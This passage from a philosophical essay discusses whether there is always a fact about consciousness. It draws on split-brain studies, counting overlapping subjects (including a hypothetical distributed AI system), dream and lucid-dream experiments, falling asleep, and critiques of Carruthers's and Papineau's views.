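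The patients could not compare things on opposite sides of their visual field, as in the classic findings. But however they responded, they could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and often where and what it was. According to the textbooks, they should have been able to respond with the left hand only to things on the left, and in speech only to things on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness. *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) develops this into a general account in which a split-brain patient is one conscious agent who cannot combine what the two halves of the visual system receive.

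Michael Gazzaniga, who has studied split-brain patients since the 1960s, thinks one hemisphere may have been cueing the other. If the right hemisphere sees a flash and makes the head move slightly, the left hemisphere can detect the movement and give the right answer. Two minds could cooperate this way without becoming one. Cueing more easily explains how patients report that something appeared than how they report exactly what it was, though a patient choosing between a few known options needs very little information.

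Age and recovery may also matter. According to Discover, both patients had their operations decades before the tests, and Pinto's group acknowledges that the patients' brains might have developed new ways to share information. With only two patients, nobody can say how typical they are. Even if a patient can respond to everything in view with either hand, she may not experience it all together. Bayne's switching stream could produce the same responses if attention moved to the relevant side in time.

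In 2025 Tyler Santander, Michael Miller and colleagues compared patients whose surgeons had cut the entire corpus callosum to patients whose surgeons had spared part of it. They found that about a centimetre of surviving fibres at the back could be enough to keep activity in the two hemispheres coordinated and prevent the usual signs of a split brain. Coordination fell sharply after complete cuts.

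In Lockwood's thought experiment, then, cutting fibres at a steady rate might not divide a mind at a steady rate, because most of the change might come with the last few fibres. The range in which it is unclear whether there is one subject or two would then be fairly narrow, and few real patients would fall within it. But the study measured coordination and behaviour, so it cannot show that the range is empty, or how much coordination one subject requires.

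### Counting subjects in overlapping workspaces

Nagel thought that the minds of real split-brain patients could not be counted. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, rely only on possible cases. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another and with nothing else. They take no stand on whether ordinary humans are always fully unified, but argue that on almost any theory that bases consciousness on the workings of the brain, the experiences of some possible creatures will not divide neatly into such bundles.

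Their example for the workspace theory is a mind with seven consumer systems, three in cluster A and four in cluster B. Some information reaches all seven, some reaches only A or only B, and some reaches one system in each. Suppose a sound reaches all seven systems and a colour reaches only A. If information must reach every system to count as globally broadcast, there is one subject, who hears the sound but does not see the colour. If it need only reach a whole cluster, there may be two subjects who both hear the sound, one of whom also sees the colour. The workspace theory in outline does not specify which standard is correct.

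They also imagine two alien brains that share a little tissue. At first, each alien has a million experiences of its own, and the two share only the faint sound of a distant motor, so there are plainly two subjects. The brains then slowly fuse until they share a million experiences and differ in only two, a green dot at the left edge of vision and a red dot at the right. Now there seems to be one subject who is very slightly disunified. Somewhere in the middle, there is no good reason to say either "one" or "two". The Hogan twins, who are joined at the head, may come close to this. Their brains overlap and they can report each other's sensory experiences, though they have different personalities.

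The number of subjects can be much less certain for AI. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe a conscious system of a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on the planet below, each with its own processors. If the connections are rich enough, the whole system may be one subject with many bodies. If they are sparse, there may be 201 subjects who communicate, or 200 if the computer in orbit is not conscious. An engineer could build almost anything in between, and could connect some robots more closely than others. Choosing the midpoint of 101 subjects would be misleading, because it would suggest 101 separate individuals. A map of the connections would describe the system better than any number.

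One objection is that a correct theory might always give a whole number of subjects. Integrated information theory does this. It identifies consciousness with a mathematical measure of how far a system's parts act as a whole. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that the theory gives whole numbers only because, under it, tiny changes in structure can make huge differences to the number of subjects. Supporters of the theory may accept this, but others will find it hard to believe.

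Another objection assumes that unity is a basic feature of reality, which nothing else explains. If nothing basic can be vague, then two experiences must be either definitely unified or definitely not. Anyone who thinks unity depends on how the brain works can reject that assumption, so the objection will mostly appeal to people who already think experience is something beyond the brain's activity.

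Things that overlap can also be counted. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two members but are still exactly two sets. Similarly, one could say that the fused aliens are exactly two subjects who share nearly everything. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this gives the wrong answer for a creature that thinks, acts and describes itself almost exactly as one subject would. They add that counting overlapping subjects would not help if it were unsettled whether two experiences were unified.

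That last case is more serious than the others. Every experience the fused aliens have may be definite, and so may every fact about which experiences go together. Only the use of the word "subject" is unsettled, just as it can be unsettled whether two villages that have grown together count as one village or two. Someone who knew all those facts would know everything about what the aliens felt. But if it is unsettled whether a sound and a colour are experienced together, something about the experience itself is unsettled, though there could still be a fact about whether the creature hears the sound.

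### Carruthers and Papineau on the word "key"

Carruthers and Papineau's position on split brains has to be inferred from their general arguments. When the patient says "ring" while her left hand picks out a key, Carruthers's view implies that she is conscious of "ring", because the word reaches her speech and her ability to reflect on her own experience. "Key" is harder to classify because it guides a deliberate choice and presumably reaches some memory and planning, but not speech. Whether it reaches a capacity for reflection depends on what the right hemisphere can do, which varies between patients. If a patient's right hemisphere cannot reflect, her awareness of "key" is more like a monkey's perception than an adult human's, and the negative argument implies that there is no fact about whether it is conscious.

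This is a problem for the weaker claim that Simon offered Carruthers, which says that if a being is definitely conscious, there is a fact about whether each of its states is conscious. The patient is definitely conscious, but there is no fact about whether her state of seeing "key" is conscious. Carruthers could say that this state belongs to a second being, in the right hemisphere, which is not definitely conscious. But that requires a fact about how many beings there are. If Nagel is right that there isn't one, it is unclear what the weaker claim implies about the patient.

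The "key" case is less of a problem for Papineau. Both hemispheres consist of human brain tissue, so it makes no difference whether "conscious" refers to a function or to the neurons that carry it out. If attention is enough for consciousness, the patient is conscious of "key" when she attends to it. The case is unsettled only if "conscious" might refer to states that a creature can think about, and if the right hemisphere cannot think about its own states.

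The question of how many minds a patient has fits his argument better. An ordinary person has one body, one stream of experience, one source of speech and one set of plans, so they definitely have one mind, whichever of these we count by. After the operation, these counts may differ, just as the two readings of "whale oil" began to cover different things when the petroleum product arrived.

Realists about experience can accept this too. They can say that there are facts about whether the patient is conscious of "key" and whether she experiences "key" and "ring" together, but that we settle the number of minds by deciding how to use words. Bayne and Schechter disagree about such facts. Schechter thinks the patient can have both experiences at the same time, while Bayne thinks she has them by turns.

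## Dreams, falling asleep and waking

Healthy adults dream every night, so we can't set dreamers aside as we might set aside split-brain patients, whose brains surgeons have altered. Carruthers says there is a definite fact about whether healthy adults are conscious because their workspaces broadcast to a full set of consumer systems, including those for reflection and report. But in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, when people dream most often, almost all of their muscles go limp, although their brains stay highly active. According to *Lucid Dreaming or Dreaming That You’re Dreaming?*, a region at the front of the brain that is crucial for working memory and self-reflection also becomes much less active. Dreamers normally can't report their experiences, and they seldom realise that they are dreaming. If reflection and report make it definite that an adult is conscious, it is unclear why there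 should still be a fact about whether the same adult is conscious while dreaming.

### Malcolm's and Dennett's doubts

The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that people who are sound asleep have no experiences, and he thought this followed from the meaning of the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) quotes a comparison he made in 1959. If a man climbs a mountain in a dream, it does not follow that he climbed one while asleep, and Malcolm said the same of what the man thinks and feels in the dream. Malcolm held that the only criterion of whether people had dreamt was what they said when they woke up. He therefore objected when researchers began using REM sleep to measure when dreams happened and how long they lasted, because he thought this changed the concept of dreaming.

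Nagel replied in 1959 that even if Malcolm was right about the word "experience", it would not follow that nothing goes on in our minds while we dream. Other critics said that scientists do not need a conclusive test, and can accept whichever explanation is simplest and predicts the evidence best. Malcolm's view also differs from the view that there is no fact about consciousness in the disputed cases. He thought it follows from what our words mean that a sound sleeper is not conscious, whereas Carruthers and Papineau think our concepts do not settle those cases.

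In "Are Dreams Experiences?" (1976), Dennett gave another reason to doubt that dreams are experiences. On the ordinary view, the brain composes a dream, the sleeper experiences it, and the brain stores a memory of it. Dennett suggested that the brain might instead put a finished story straight into memory, like a cassette ready to play, without the sleeper experiencing it. The person would wake up and seem to remember events they had never experienced, so the remembering would be conscious even though the dream had not been.

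A dream that Alfred Maury described in 1861 makes this idea less strange. He had a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with him under the guillotine, and he woke to find that his headboard had fallen on his neck. It is hard to see how the dream could have been leading up to a blow he had no reason to expect. The puzzle disappears if his brain made up the whole story just after the headboard fell.

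Susan Blackmore comes closer to saying that there is no fact about dreams. *A retroselection theory of dreams* proposes that many processes go on at once in REM sleep, none of them either in or out of consciousness. On waking, a person puts together one story from scraps of memory, and could have put together many others. This resembles what Dennett and Kinsbourne say about the moving spot, but it applies to a whole dream instead of a fifth of a second.

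Waking reports cannot distinguish between these accounts, because the dreamer would be equally sincere whichever was true. If recordings from sleeping people showed that dreams take time, that would count against the account in which the brain inserts the story at the moment of waking. But the brain might still compose the story unconsciously during the night. A sleeper who could think and act deliberately during the dream would be better evidence, because a memory not yet recalled could not explain that.

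In a passage quoted in *The Inception Files*, Dennett also says that "drawing the lines around experience" to include dreams would be justified if the body is largely inactive while we dream but most of the brain areas that govern waking activity are working. His wording suggests that he saw whether dreams are experiences as partly a decision about where to draw a line.

### Sleepers who answer questions

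In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows they are dreaming. Dennett objected in 1979 that waking reports prove little, because a person might merely have dreamt of being aware that they were dreaming. Keith Hearne and Stephen LaBerge independently found a way to get evidence during the dream. Because the eyes still move in REM sleep, they asked lucid dreamers to look left and right a set number of times. The signals appeared while recordings of brain activity showed REM sleep, and they matched what the dreamers later reported. When lucid dreamers used eye movements to mark the beginning and end of a count to ten, they took about as long as they did when awake, but dreamed squats took 44.5 per cent longer than real ones.

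Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, asked sleepers questions they could not have prepared for. Four laboratories tested 36 people, who had generally practised receiving questions and answering with eye or face movements. A 19-year-old American signalled that he was in a lucid dream and then heard "8 minus 6". Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice, and he gave the same answer when the experimenters repeated the question.

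The experimenters asked questions 158 times during lucid dreams. The dreamers answered correctly 18 per cent of the time, answered wrongly 3 per cent of the time and did not respond about 60 per cent of the time. Their other responses were unclear. Only six people answered correctly, but correct answers outnumbered wrong ones by nearly six to one, which would be unlikely if the dreamers were guessing.

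A response during sleep does not always show that the sleeper is conscious. Konkoly and colleagues mention an epileptic patient who received 20 laser pulses to the hand during REM sleep, each hot enough to have been painful if she had been awake. She moved a finger after 11 of them, as she had done when awake, but later remembered nothing. She may have responded out of habit. Answering a new sum takes more than habit, because the dreamer has to understand it, work it out and remember how to signal the result. Carruthers and Papineau can therefore say that these lucid dreamers were definitely conscious, as they can say of paralysed patients who follow commands mentally.

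This is strong evidence that Dennett's cassette hypothesis is wrong about lucid dreams. But he was right to distrust people's memories of dreaming. A German participant correctly answered "4 minus 0" but afterwards remembered the question as "4 plus 0", and some people did not remember the exchange at all.

The results may not transfer to ordinary dreams, because lucid dreamers have recovered some of the abilities whose loss makes dreaming a hard case. When Martin Dresler and his colleagues scanned four lucid dreamers, the frontal region involved in reflection was more active than in ordinary REM sleep. Konkoly and colleagues also asked questions 379 times when there was no sign of lucidity. They got no response 366 times, 11 unclear responses, one wrong answer and one right one. The lack of response doesn't show that ordinary dreamers are unconscious, because lucid dreamers usually failed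 to respond too.

Better evidence about ordinary dreams comes from people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who lack the normal paralysis and may move as if running or fighting off an attacker while asleep. When they wake, they often report dreams that match what they did. A defender of Dennett could answer that the brain unconsciously produced both the movements and the story. Complicated behaviour during sleep does not guarantee experience. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, interviewed people immediately after episodes of sleepwalking and similar behaviour, and in 19 per cent of the reports people said they had experienced nothing.

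### Brain activity before people wake

Researchers can also study ordinary dreams by waking people and asking what, if anything, they were just experiencing. In 2017, Siclari, Baird and colleagues, in *The neural correlates of dreaming*, woke 32 people a total of 233 times and seven trained volunteers a total of 815 times, while recording brain activity with 256 electrodes. In both REM sleep and other stages, slow brain waves in a region at the back of the brain were weaker before people reported a dream than before they reported no experience. When people had dreamt of faces, an area that specialises in seeing faces during waking life was more active.

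They then used this sign to predict what seven other people would say when woken from non-REM sleep. Of 36 predictions that a person would report a dream, 33 were right, as were 21 of 26 predictions that the person would report nothing, for an overall accuracy of 87 per cent.

Later results have been mixed. A program that had to pick out the dream from two recordings, one from before a reported dream and one from before a report of no experience, would be right half the time by guessing. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) pooled 2,643 awakenings from 20 sets of data. In the six sets used for predictions, with only three electrodes, the best programs would be right about 59 per cent of the time for non-REM sleep and 70 per cent for REM sleep. *Neural Signatures of Conscious Experience During Sleep* (Selte, Haworth and colleagues) used 185 electrodes and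 698 awakenings, and the figure was 82 per cent. But in *The Dream Catcher experiment* (2020), analysts who did not know what the sleepers had reported found no markers of dreaming in the strength of the sleepers' brain waves.

Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, objects that researchers still depend on reports people make after waking, which may be incomplete or altered. A brain signal that predicts these reports might therefore indicate that someone will remember a dream, rather than that they are having one. Siclari and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because the signal at the back of the brain also appeared before awakenings in which people were sure they had been dreaming but could not remember what about. But people who said they had experienced nothing may have forgotten that they had dreamt at all.

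These studies make it unlikely that the brain invents ordinary dreams at the moment of waking. The brain might still compose them unconsciously during the night, since composing a story about a face might well use its face area. But there is little reason to prefer that hypothesis. Ordinary dreams seem to involve much of the same activity as waking perception, and people can move in and out of lucidity during a single dream. It would be odd if they began to experience the scenery only when they realised it was a dream, unless experience requires that kind of reflection.

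The location of the activity could create a different problem for Carruthers. Lampros Perogamvros, one of Siclari's colleagues, told The Scientist for *Scientists identify more precise neural correlates of dreaming* that consciousness depends on a restricted region at the back of the brain, not on a broad network that includes the front. If he is right, the workspace theory is probably wrong, and Carruthers's argument about animals loses its starting point. The sleep researcher Robert Stickgold thought the claim went too far. Carruthers thinks that information must reach the front of the brain to be conscious. In a reply below *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he cites recordings from monkeys that saw a different picture with each eye, in which certain cells at the front were active only when a picture of a face dominated the other. Dreams do not refute him, because reduced activity at the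 front is still activity, and Selte and colleagues made their best predictions by combining signals from the front and back.

### Having an ability and being able to use it

We have to infer what Carruthers should say about ordinary dreamers. Suppose Ben dreams he is late for a train. His workspace broadcasts the sight of the platform and a feeling of panic, but the systems he would need to reflect on them are largely shut down. (Not every ordinary dream is like this, since a person could presumably think "this is horrible" without realising they were dreaming.) To apply Carruthers's counterfactual test, we ask whether Ben would judge his state to be like Anna's if his mind had the dispositions behind her use of "this".

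A sleeping woman can swim in the sense that she still knows how, although she cannot do it until she wakes up. Similarly, Ben still has the ability to think about his experiences, although he cannot use it at the moment. Carruthers says that the test cannot be applied to minds "incapable" of such thoughts, which seems to describe a monkey better than it describes Ben. Lucid dreams support this distinction, because they show that a person can regain the use of this ability while still asleep.

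But restoring the ability might change the experience Ben is asked to judge, because becoming lucid typically makes a dream more vivid. Dreamless sleep is a harder problem. Ben has the same ability then, but we can imagine him using it only by imagining him awake or dreaming. He would then judge correctly that he was having an experience, but that would not show that he had been having one before we made the change. Simon's problem about the goldfish therefore also arises for a healthy adult.

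So having the ability is not enough. Carruthers can add that the workspace must already be broadcasting something, as it is when Ben dreams of the train and presumably is not when he sleeps without dreaming. But he must then say whether the receiving systems have to be working or only to exist. The table shows when there would be a definite fact that the person was conscious, assuming that the workspace is broadcasting in every case.

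| | Has developed and kept the ability to reflect | Could use it now | Definite if having the ability is enough | Definite only if they could use it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucid dreamer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben, dreaming of the train | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sedated adult who cannot reflect | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adult who has lost the ability through injury | No | No | No | No |
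| One-year-old | No | No | No | No |

An adult absorbed in a film is not reflecting either, but could start at any moment, so they count as awake in the ordinary way.

If having the ability is enough, the sedated adult is exempt from the denial and the infant is not. This result is hard to defend, though Carruthers might welcome it. If a drug left an adult with only the systems that work in a one-year-old, and a nurse pricked the adult and a one-year-old with a needle, it would be definitely true that the adult felt it, but there would be no fact about the child, even though the same systems were responding in both. The difference would depend on parts of the adult's brain that were doing nothing at the time. Similarly, there would be a fact about a patient whose ability to reflect was blocked by a drug, but none about a patient whose brain was responding in the same way after an injury had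 destroyed that ability.

The other choice fits better with a theory about what the workspace broadcasts and what receives it. But then there would be no fact about whether Ben is conscious during his dream, and Carruthers could no longer say there is always one about healthy adults. It would make no difference if Ben forgot the dream, because Carruthers accepts that there may be conscious contents nobody remembers or reports, although he says any belief in them has to come from theory.

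Papineau has less difficulty with dreams, and they might even change what his argument implies about newborns, though this is also an inference. His method rules out any property that is missing when people have the experiences they report. If dream reports count, and people were not thinking about their own mental states in those dreams, then consciousness cannot consist in such thoughts. That removes the candidate that left it unsettled whether newborns and cats are conscious. Someone who favours higher-order thought could reply that dreamers do have such thoughts but do not notice them.

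### Drifting off

In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers says that there is definitely something it is like to be only partly awake. On his account, a man who falls asleep with the radio on has a series of definite but increasingly dim experiences, and then none. Schwitzgebel, however, suggests in *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* that when someone wakes from dreamless sleep or an anaesthetic, there may be a moment when it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they are having confused experiences.

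A reader of Schwitzgebel's post proposed the state just before sleep as a borderline case of consciousness. People in this state may see a cow dissolve into a flock of birds and then into a woman's face, with no surrounding world and no sense of being part of the scene. But by Schwitzgebel's standard, someone who definitely sees an image of a cow is definitely conscious, so any borderline moment would have to come after the last definite image. Dreams whose content people cannot recall are not good examples either, because these people are sure they experienced something.

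Waking people to ask them is unlikely to settle whether sleepers are ever in a borderline state between conscious and unconscious. In Wong and colleagues' database, people reported experiences less often when they woke from deeper non-REM sleep. This could mean that more of them had been definitely unconscious, or that more had been in a borderline state. The database sorts reports into experience, experience without recall and no experience, with no separate category for borderline states. It is also hard to know what a person would remember of such a state.

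Carruthers can appeal to ignition, since a sound either crosses the threshold for broadcasting or does not. But much of the evidence for that threshold comes from people who are fully awake, with all their consumer systems working. These systems may not all shut down at once as a person falls asleep. Suppose the man with the radio loses, over 20 seconds, the ability to plan, then to reflect, then to store what he hears, while each sound that crosses the threshold reaches fewer systems than the last. At first he definitely hears a faint voice, as Carruthers says, and by the end he definitely hears nothing, because no system receives anything. In between, his mind resembles a waking adult's only to some extent, and Carruthers gives that same reason for saying there is no fact about infants.

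If only working systems count, Carruthers should accept that for part of the 20 seconds there is no fact about whether the man hears the radio. He would not call this a borderline experience, but he and Schwitzgebel would agree that the question has no true answer. Antony and Simon would insist that there was no borderline moment. Sleep researchers could measure how quickly the systems shut down. If they all shut down within a few milliseconds, there would be a fact about almost every moment of falling asleep. If they took half a minute, Carruthers would have to accept a much longer period in which there is no fact about whether a healthy adult is conscious.

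## Whether the denial reaches ordinary adults and undermines itself

Carruthers could probably accept that, for a few seconds each night, there is no fact about whether a man hears his radio. It would be much worse for him if there were also no fact about whether the man hears it when he is wide awake. Most of the evidence for the workspace theory comes from ordinary waking adults, so Carruthers would lose the basis of his argument about animals.

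### No two adults are alike

Black thinks Carruthers's reasoning has this result. Adults differ in what they can perceive, think and do, both individually and across cultures, and presumably their minds work somewhat differently too. Suppose that Anna applies Carruthers's reasoning to everyone else:

1. Anna knows that she is conscious, and in her case consciousness is the broadcasting of information to the particular systems she has.
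2. Other adults have systems that differ from hers in various respects and to various extents.
3. Nothing settles which differences matter, or how large they can be before someone no longer has "a state like this".
4. Therefore there is no fact about whether any other adult is conscious.

The third step is what Carruthers says about monkeys, so he needs a reason to reject it for Ben, another healthy adult.

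Black quotes a passage from Carruthers that might exempt other adults from the denial. Carruthers allows that some minds may be so similar to human ones that they count as conscious on "any reasonable way of weighting the different components and dimensions". He is writing about animals and doubts that many would qualify, but other adults are much better candidates. Suppose Anna scores 10 on each of three components (speech and reflection, planning, and long-term memory), while Ben scores 9, 8 and 7. However we weight the three, Ben's average will be between 7 and 9, compared with Anna's 10. A monkey that scores 1, 7 and 7 could average anywhere from 1 to 7. The choice of weights therefore matters much less for Ben than for the monkey.

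But the result also depends on where we put the boundary. Ben is conscious on every weighting if it is at 5, and on none if it is at 9.5. Carruthers can say that 9.5 is unreasonable, but he also says that nothing in Anna's concept fixes the boundary, so Black can fairly ask what makes one boundary reasonable and another not.

Carruthers's best answer is his counterfactual test. Ben can already think about his experiences, so giving him the dispositions behind Anna's use of "this" would hardly change him. It does not matter that his memory is worse than hers. If the test is right, the third step is false for healthy adults but not for monkeys.

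A reader of *The Positive Semantic Argument* raised a worry like Black's. The reader said that no two people's experiences depend on identical events, so someone would have to stipulate how much similarity is enough for humans too. Carruthers replied only to a different part of the comment.

Barcellos doubts that people's dispositions are as uniform as the test requires. Carruthers takes people's ability to puzzle over consciousness as evidence that they have thoughts like his, but Barcellos cites a 2021 study by Rodrigo Díaz suggesting that the relevant intuitions are not very widespread. This is not a serious problem for Ben, who may never have found consciousness puzzling and still be able to think "this is horrible" about a toothache. Differences in disposition matter more for marginal states. If Anna would count a faint background mood as "like this" and Ben would not, whether it counts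 may depend on whose concept we use.

So Carruthers can resist Black's conclusion only with the counterfactual test. The negative argument alone does not limit the denial to other species. If he gave up the test because of what it implies about goldfish, he would also lose his reason for saying that there are facts about whether other adults are conscious.

### What the experiments have to assume

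Black expects Carruthers to say that scientists can use people's testimony to find out which humans are conscious and what they have in common. He replies that scientists must also know which humans are *not* conscious. A satisfactory theory might apply only to humans, he says, but it can't apply to only some of them. His argument can be put like this:

1. The workspace theory is an account of the difference between what is conscious and what is not.
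2. To support it, scientists need cases of both kinds.
3. If there is no fact about infants and some patients, they are not cases of either kind.
4. Therefore scientists lack the cases they need.

The conclusion does not follow, because scientists can find both conscious and unconscious mental states in healthy adults. The experiments Carruthers relies on compare a picture that a volunteer sees with one that a mask hides from the same volunteer. They require some of the adult's mental states to be definitely unconscious, not the adult as a whole.

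Black also argues that much of the usual evidence for the theory comes from animals, and that Carruthers weakens that evidence by defining the workspace partly by abilities that only humans have. Carruthers can answer this because he treats the monkey recordings he cites as evidence only about access to information, not about experience, and assumes that access works in a similar way in humans. The recordings can therefore help support a theory of human consciousness even if there is no fact about whether monkeys are conscious.

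Matthias Michel (2021) raises a harder version of the objection in his review of *Human and Animal Minds*. A bee's brain may sometimes broadcast information on a small scale, and Carruthers says there is no fact about whether the bee is conscious when this happens. Human brains also contain many small broadcasts, for example in the visual pathway that guides movement. Michel asks why, if there is a fact about whether those are conscious, the same reasoning would not establish one about the bee. If there is no such fact, then there is no fact about whether anything in a human mind happens unconsciously, and the experiments would have nothing definitely unconscious to compare with conscious perception.

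In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers counts masked pictures and movement signals as unconscious. He can again use the counterfactual test to defend this classification. Anna already has the dispositions behind her use of "this", and they do not lead her to judge that she has an experience of the masked picture. A bee has no comparable ability to judge its own states. So there may be a definite answer about whether the small broadcasts in Anna's brain are conscious, but none about those in the bee's.

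This is a real difference, but it depends on what each small broadcast is connected to. Suppose the same circuit could work in Anna's brain and in a simple animal. Its activity would be definitely unconscious in Anna, because her system for reflection cannot detect it, but there would be no fact about whether it was conscious in the animal. Carruthers can accept this because he thinks whether a state is conscious depends only on its content and what receives it. Someone who thinks there might be experiences that reflection cannot detect will say Carruthers has just assumed that the small broadcasts are unconscious.

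Michel also questions the experiments because researchers usually make a picture invisible by weakening its signal until people can barely tell what it shows. The difference in brain activity may then reflect how well people can perform a task, not whether they are conscious of the picture. This weakens Carruthers's reason for preferring the workspace theory to the belief that there is a fact about whether animals are conscious, though it doesn't make his position inconsistent. Michel does not think the theory has enough support for anyone to give up that belief.

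### Clear cases beside unclear ones

Papineau and Carruthers can both say that unclear cases do not make clear ones unclear, so there could be a fact about whether adults are conscious and none about whether young children are.

Suppose there are just three permissible ways to make "conscious" exact, and that humans become conscious at 3 months on the first, 12 months on the second, and 4 years on the third.

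| Claim | If consciousness starts at 3 months | If it starts at 12 months | If it starts at 4 years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A six-month-old is conscious | True | False | False | Unsettled |
| A two-year-old is conscious | True | True | False | Unsettled |
| A six-year-old is conscious | True | True | True | Definitely true |
| A healthy adult is conscious | True | True | True | Definitely true |
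| If a two-year-old is conscious, so is a healthy adult | True | True | True | Definitely true |

A researcher who studies adults need not choose between these starting points, because the adults are conscious on all three. The researcher can even draw some conclusions connecting adults with two-year-olds, as the last row illustrates.

Birch calls indeterminacy mild when it concerns only a few species, such as those in which a brain structure was still evolving. He calls it radical when it comes from having too many candidate properties, as in Papineau's account, because it may then affect most animals. Even radical indeterminacy does not affect someone who reports a headache and has all the candidate properties.

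The reply works if the three starting points are the only permissible ones. But if we add a starting point of 25, when a person's ability to plan is fully mature, it becomes unsettled whether a 20-year-old student is conscious. If we add one that requires Anna's exact abilities, it becomes unsettled whether anyone but Anna is conscious. The method of precisifications determines what follows only after we have chosen which starting points are permissible, so Black's question about what fixes the clear cases remains.

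Papineau can say that ordinary use of the word rules out both proposals, because nobody who understands "conscious" would withhold it from a student describing her headache. He can add that healthy adults share the relevant functions and neurons, unless their brains differ in the way he imagines men's and women's might. But most people would also call a two-year-old with earache conscious. If ordinary use rules out consciousness starting at 25, it probably also rules out its starting at 4. Papineau can therefore protect adults this way, but he would probably have to accept that the two-year-old is definitely conscious too, leaving only the younger baby's case unsettled.

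Carruthers can't appeal to ordinary use, because he says that what we tend to think about other creatures is irrelevant. He can use the counterfactual test to rule out consciousness starting at 25, since a 20-year-old can think about her own experiences. The test doesn't rule out a start at 4 if two-year-olds can't yet think about theirs. He can therefore keep his view of children, but as with Ben, the clear status of adults depends on the test.

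### A child who becomes definitely conscious

Even if there are facts about adults, Carruthers may contradict himself about children. In his review of *Human and Animal Minds*, Simon explains that Carruthers requires any theory of consciousness to meet four conditions. It must allow that people can consciously distinguish more than they have concepts for, accept that much perception is unconscious, explain how people come to imagine zombies, and treat consciousness as all-or-nothing. Carruthers uses the last condition, along with others, to reject several rival theories, including integrated information theory and Ned Block's theory that consciousness depends on a fragile short-term memory.

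The book says that "in humans, at any rate", every mental state is either definitely conscious or definitely not. About forty pages later, it says that there is sometimes no fact about infants. Simon asks whether consciousness is all-or-nothing in those infants. If it isn't, the condition fails for some humans. If it is, even though there is no fact about whether they are conscious, supporters of rival theories can say the same about their own unclear cases. For example, someone who identifies consciousness with a measure that rises gradually could say that consciousness is all-or-nothing but there is no fact about the middle of the scale.

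Carruthers hinted at an answer in a 2017 talk, where he suggested that the concept of consciousness may be all-or-nothing although the property it picks out is not, much as a form might offer only "yes" and "no" for something that comes in degrees. This explains how an infant can fit neither answer. But the same explanation works for rival theories, so it does not remove Simon's difficulty. Without this condition, Carruthers would have one fewer argument for his own theory. He could still reject the rivals he now rejects on this ground, because he thinks they also fail to account for unconscious perception and for thoughts about zombies.

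Simon's repair applies the claim only to definitely conscious beings, each of whose states must then be either definitely conscious or definitely not.

A growing child, Mira, provides a test. Suppose there are two permissible ways to make "conscious" exact. The first counts a state as conscious if the workspace broadcasts it to planning and memory. The second also requires that Mira be able to think about the state as an experience. Suppose too that she learns to think about her pains as experiences before she can do the same with her experiences of colour.

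| | If planning and memory are enough | If reflection is needed too | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one, Mira is conscious | True | False | Unsettled |
| At three, her earache is conscious | True | True | Definitely true |
| At three, Mira is conscious | True | True | Definitely true |
| At three, her perception of a yellow bus is conscious | True | False | Unsettled |
| At six, her perception of a yellow bus is conscious | True | True | Definitely true |

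The repaired claim fits Mira at one, when she is not definitely conscious, and at six. But at three she is definitely conscious because of her earache, while there is still no fact about whether her perception of the bus is conscious, and the repaired claim rules out that combination.

Carruthers could answer that children gain the ability to think about all their experiences in a single step. Psychologists could investigate that, but it would be surprising if children acquired such a complicated ability that way. He could instead restrict the claim to people who have every system that a healthy adult has. That would fit the evidence about ignition, which comes mostly from such people.

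Neither restricted claim covers monkeys, so Carruthers would need another reason to deny that they are conscious to some degree.

### Content that comes in degrees

Barcellos argues that Carruthers's theory conflicts with the all-or-nothing claim even in healthy adults. His argument is short:

1. Consciousness is nothing but globally broadcast nonconceptual content.
2. Representational content comes in degrees.
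3. Therefore consciousness comes in degrees.
4. But Carruthers says that consciousness is all-or-nothing, so his view is contradictory.

To support the second step, Barcellos starts with an example from Michael Tye. The word "meat" may once have meant anything edible and later come to mean only flesh. The change was probably gradual, so at some point it was unclear what people who used the word were representing. Barcellos finds it implausible that the change was gradual for a town but sudden for each speaker, because a man who has always used "meat" for anything edible will adjust slowly and need correcting by his friends.

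That example concerns concepts, and Carruthers identifies consciousness with nonconceptual content. Barcellos therefore adds examples from perception. One is a drawing that people can see as either a rat or a man's face. He says people shift gradually between the two, and that infants and animals can have such shifts without the relevant concepts. Another is a group of neurons that represents a line. On a common account, the neurons represent the line because they track it in normal conditions, but it can be unclear which conditions are normal.

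His broadest example comes from evolution. Wings developed gradually, so some ancestor of birds had a limb that was neither definitely a wing nor definitely not one. Barcellos reports that Carruthers accepts a theory on which what a state represents depends on its biological function. If such functions evolved gradually too, there must have been states that were neither definitely representations nor definitely not.

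Carruthers can reply that these examples mix up whether a person is having an experience with what the experience represents. When the drawing looks partly like a rat and partly like a face, it may be unclear what the person's experience represents, but the person is still definitely having one. Carruthers already accepts that what people are conscious of can be more or less rich or distinct.

Barcellos says it would be ad hoc to exempt the representations involved in consciousness from the rule that representations have degrees. But Carruthers does not need an exemption, because he can accept that all content varies by degrees and say that broadcasting it is a separate matter, and is abrupt in healthy adults.

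The reply is weaker when it is unclear *whether* a state represents anything, because if a state is not definitely content, it is not definitely broadcast content. The evolutionary example is of this kind, but it mainly concerns ancient or very simple creatures, and Carruthers already denies that there are facts about whether these are conscious. When a healthy adult sees a tomato, the visual state definitely represents something. To show a contradiction about adults, Barcellos would need a state that the workspace definitely broadcasts but that is not definitely a representation, and he gives no such example.

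The argument does show that Carruthers should not say that consciousness is all-or-nothing by nature. If consciousness is a biological property, it probably has borderline cases somewhere, however strong the intuition that it has none. Michel agrees with Birch that if we must give up one intuition, it should be this one and not the intuition that there is always a fact of the matter.

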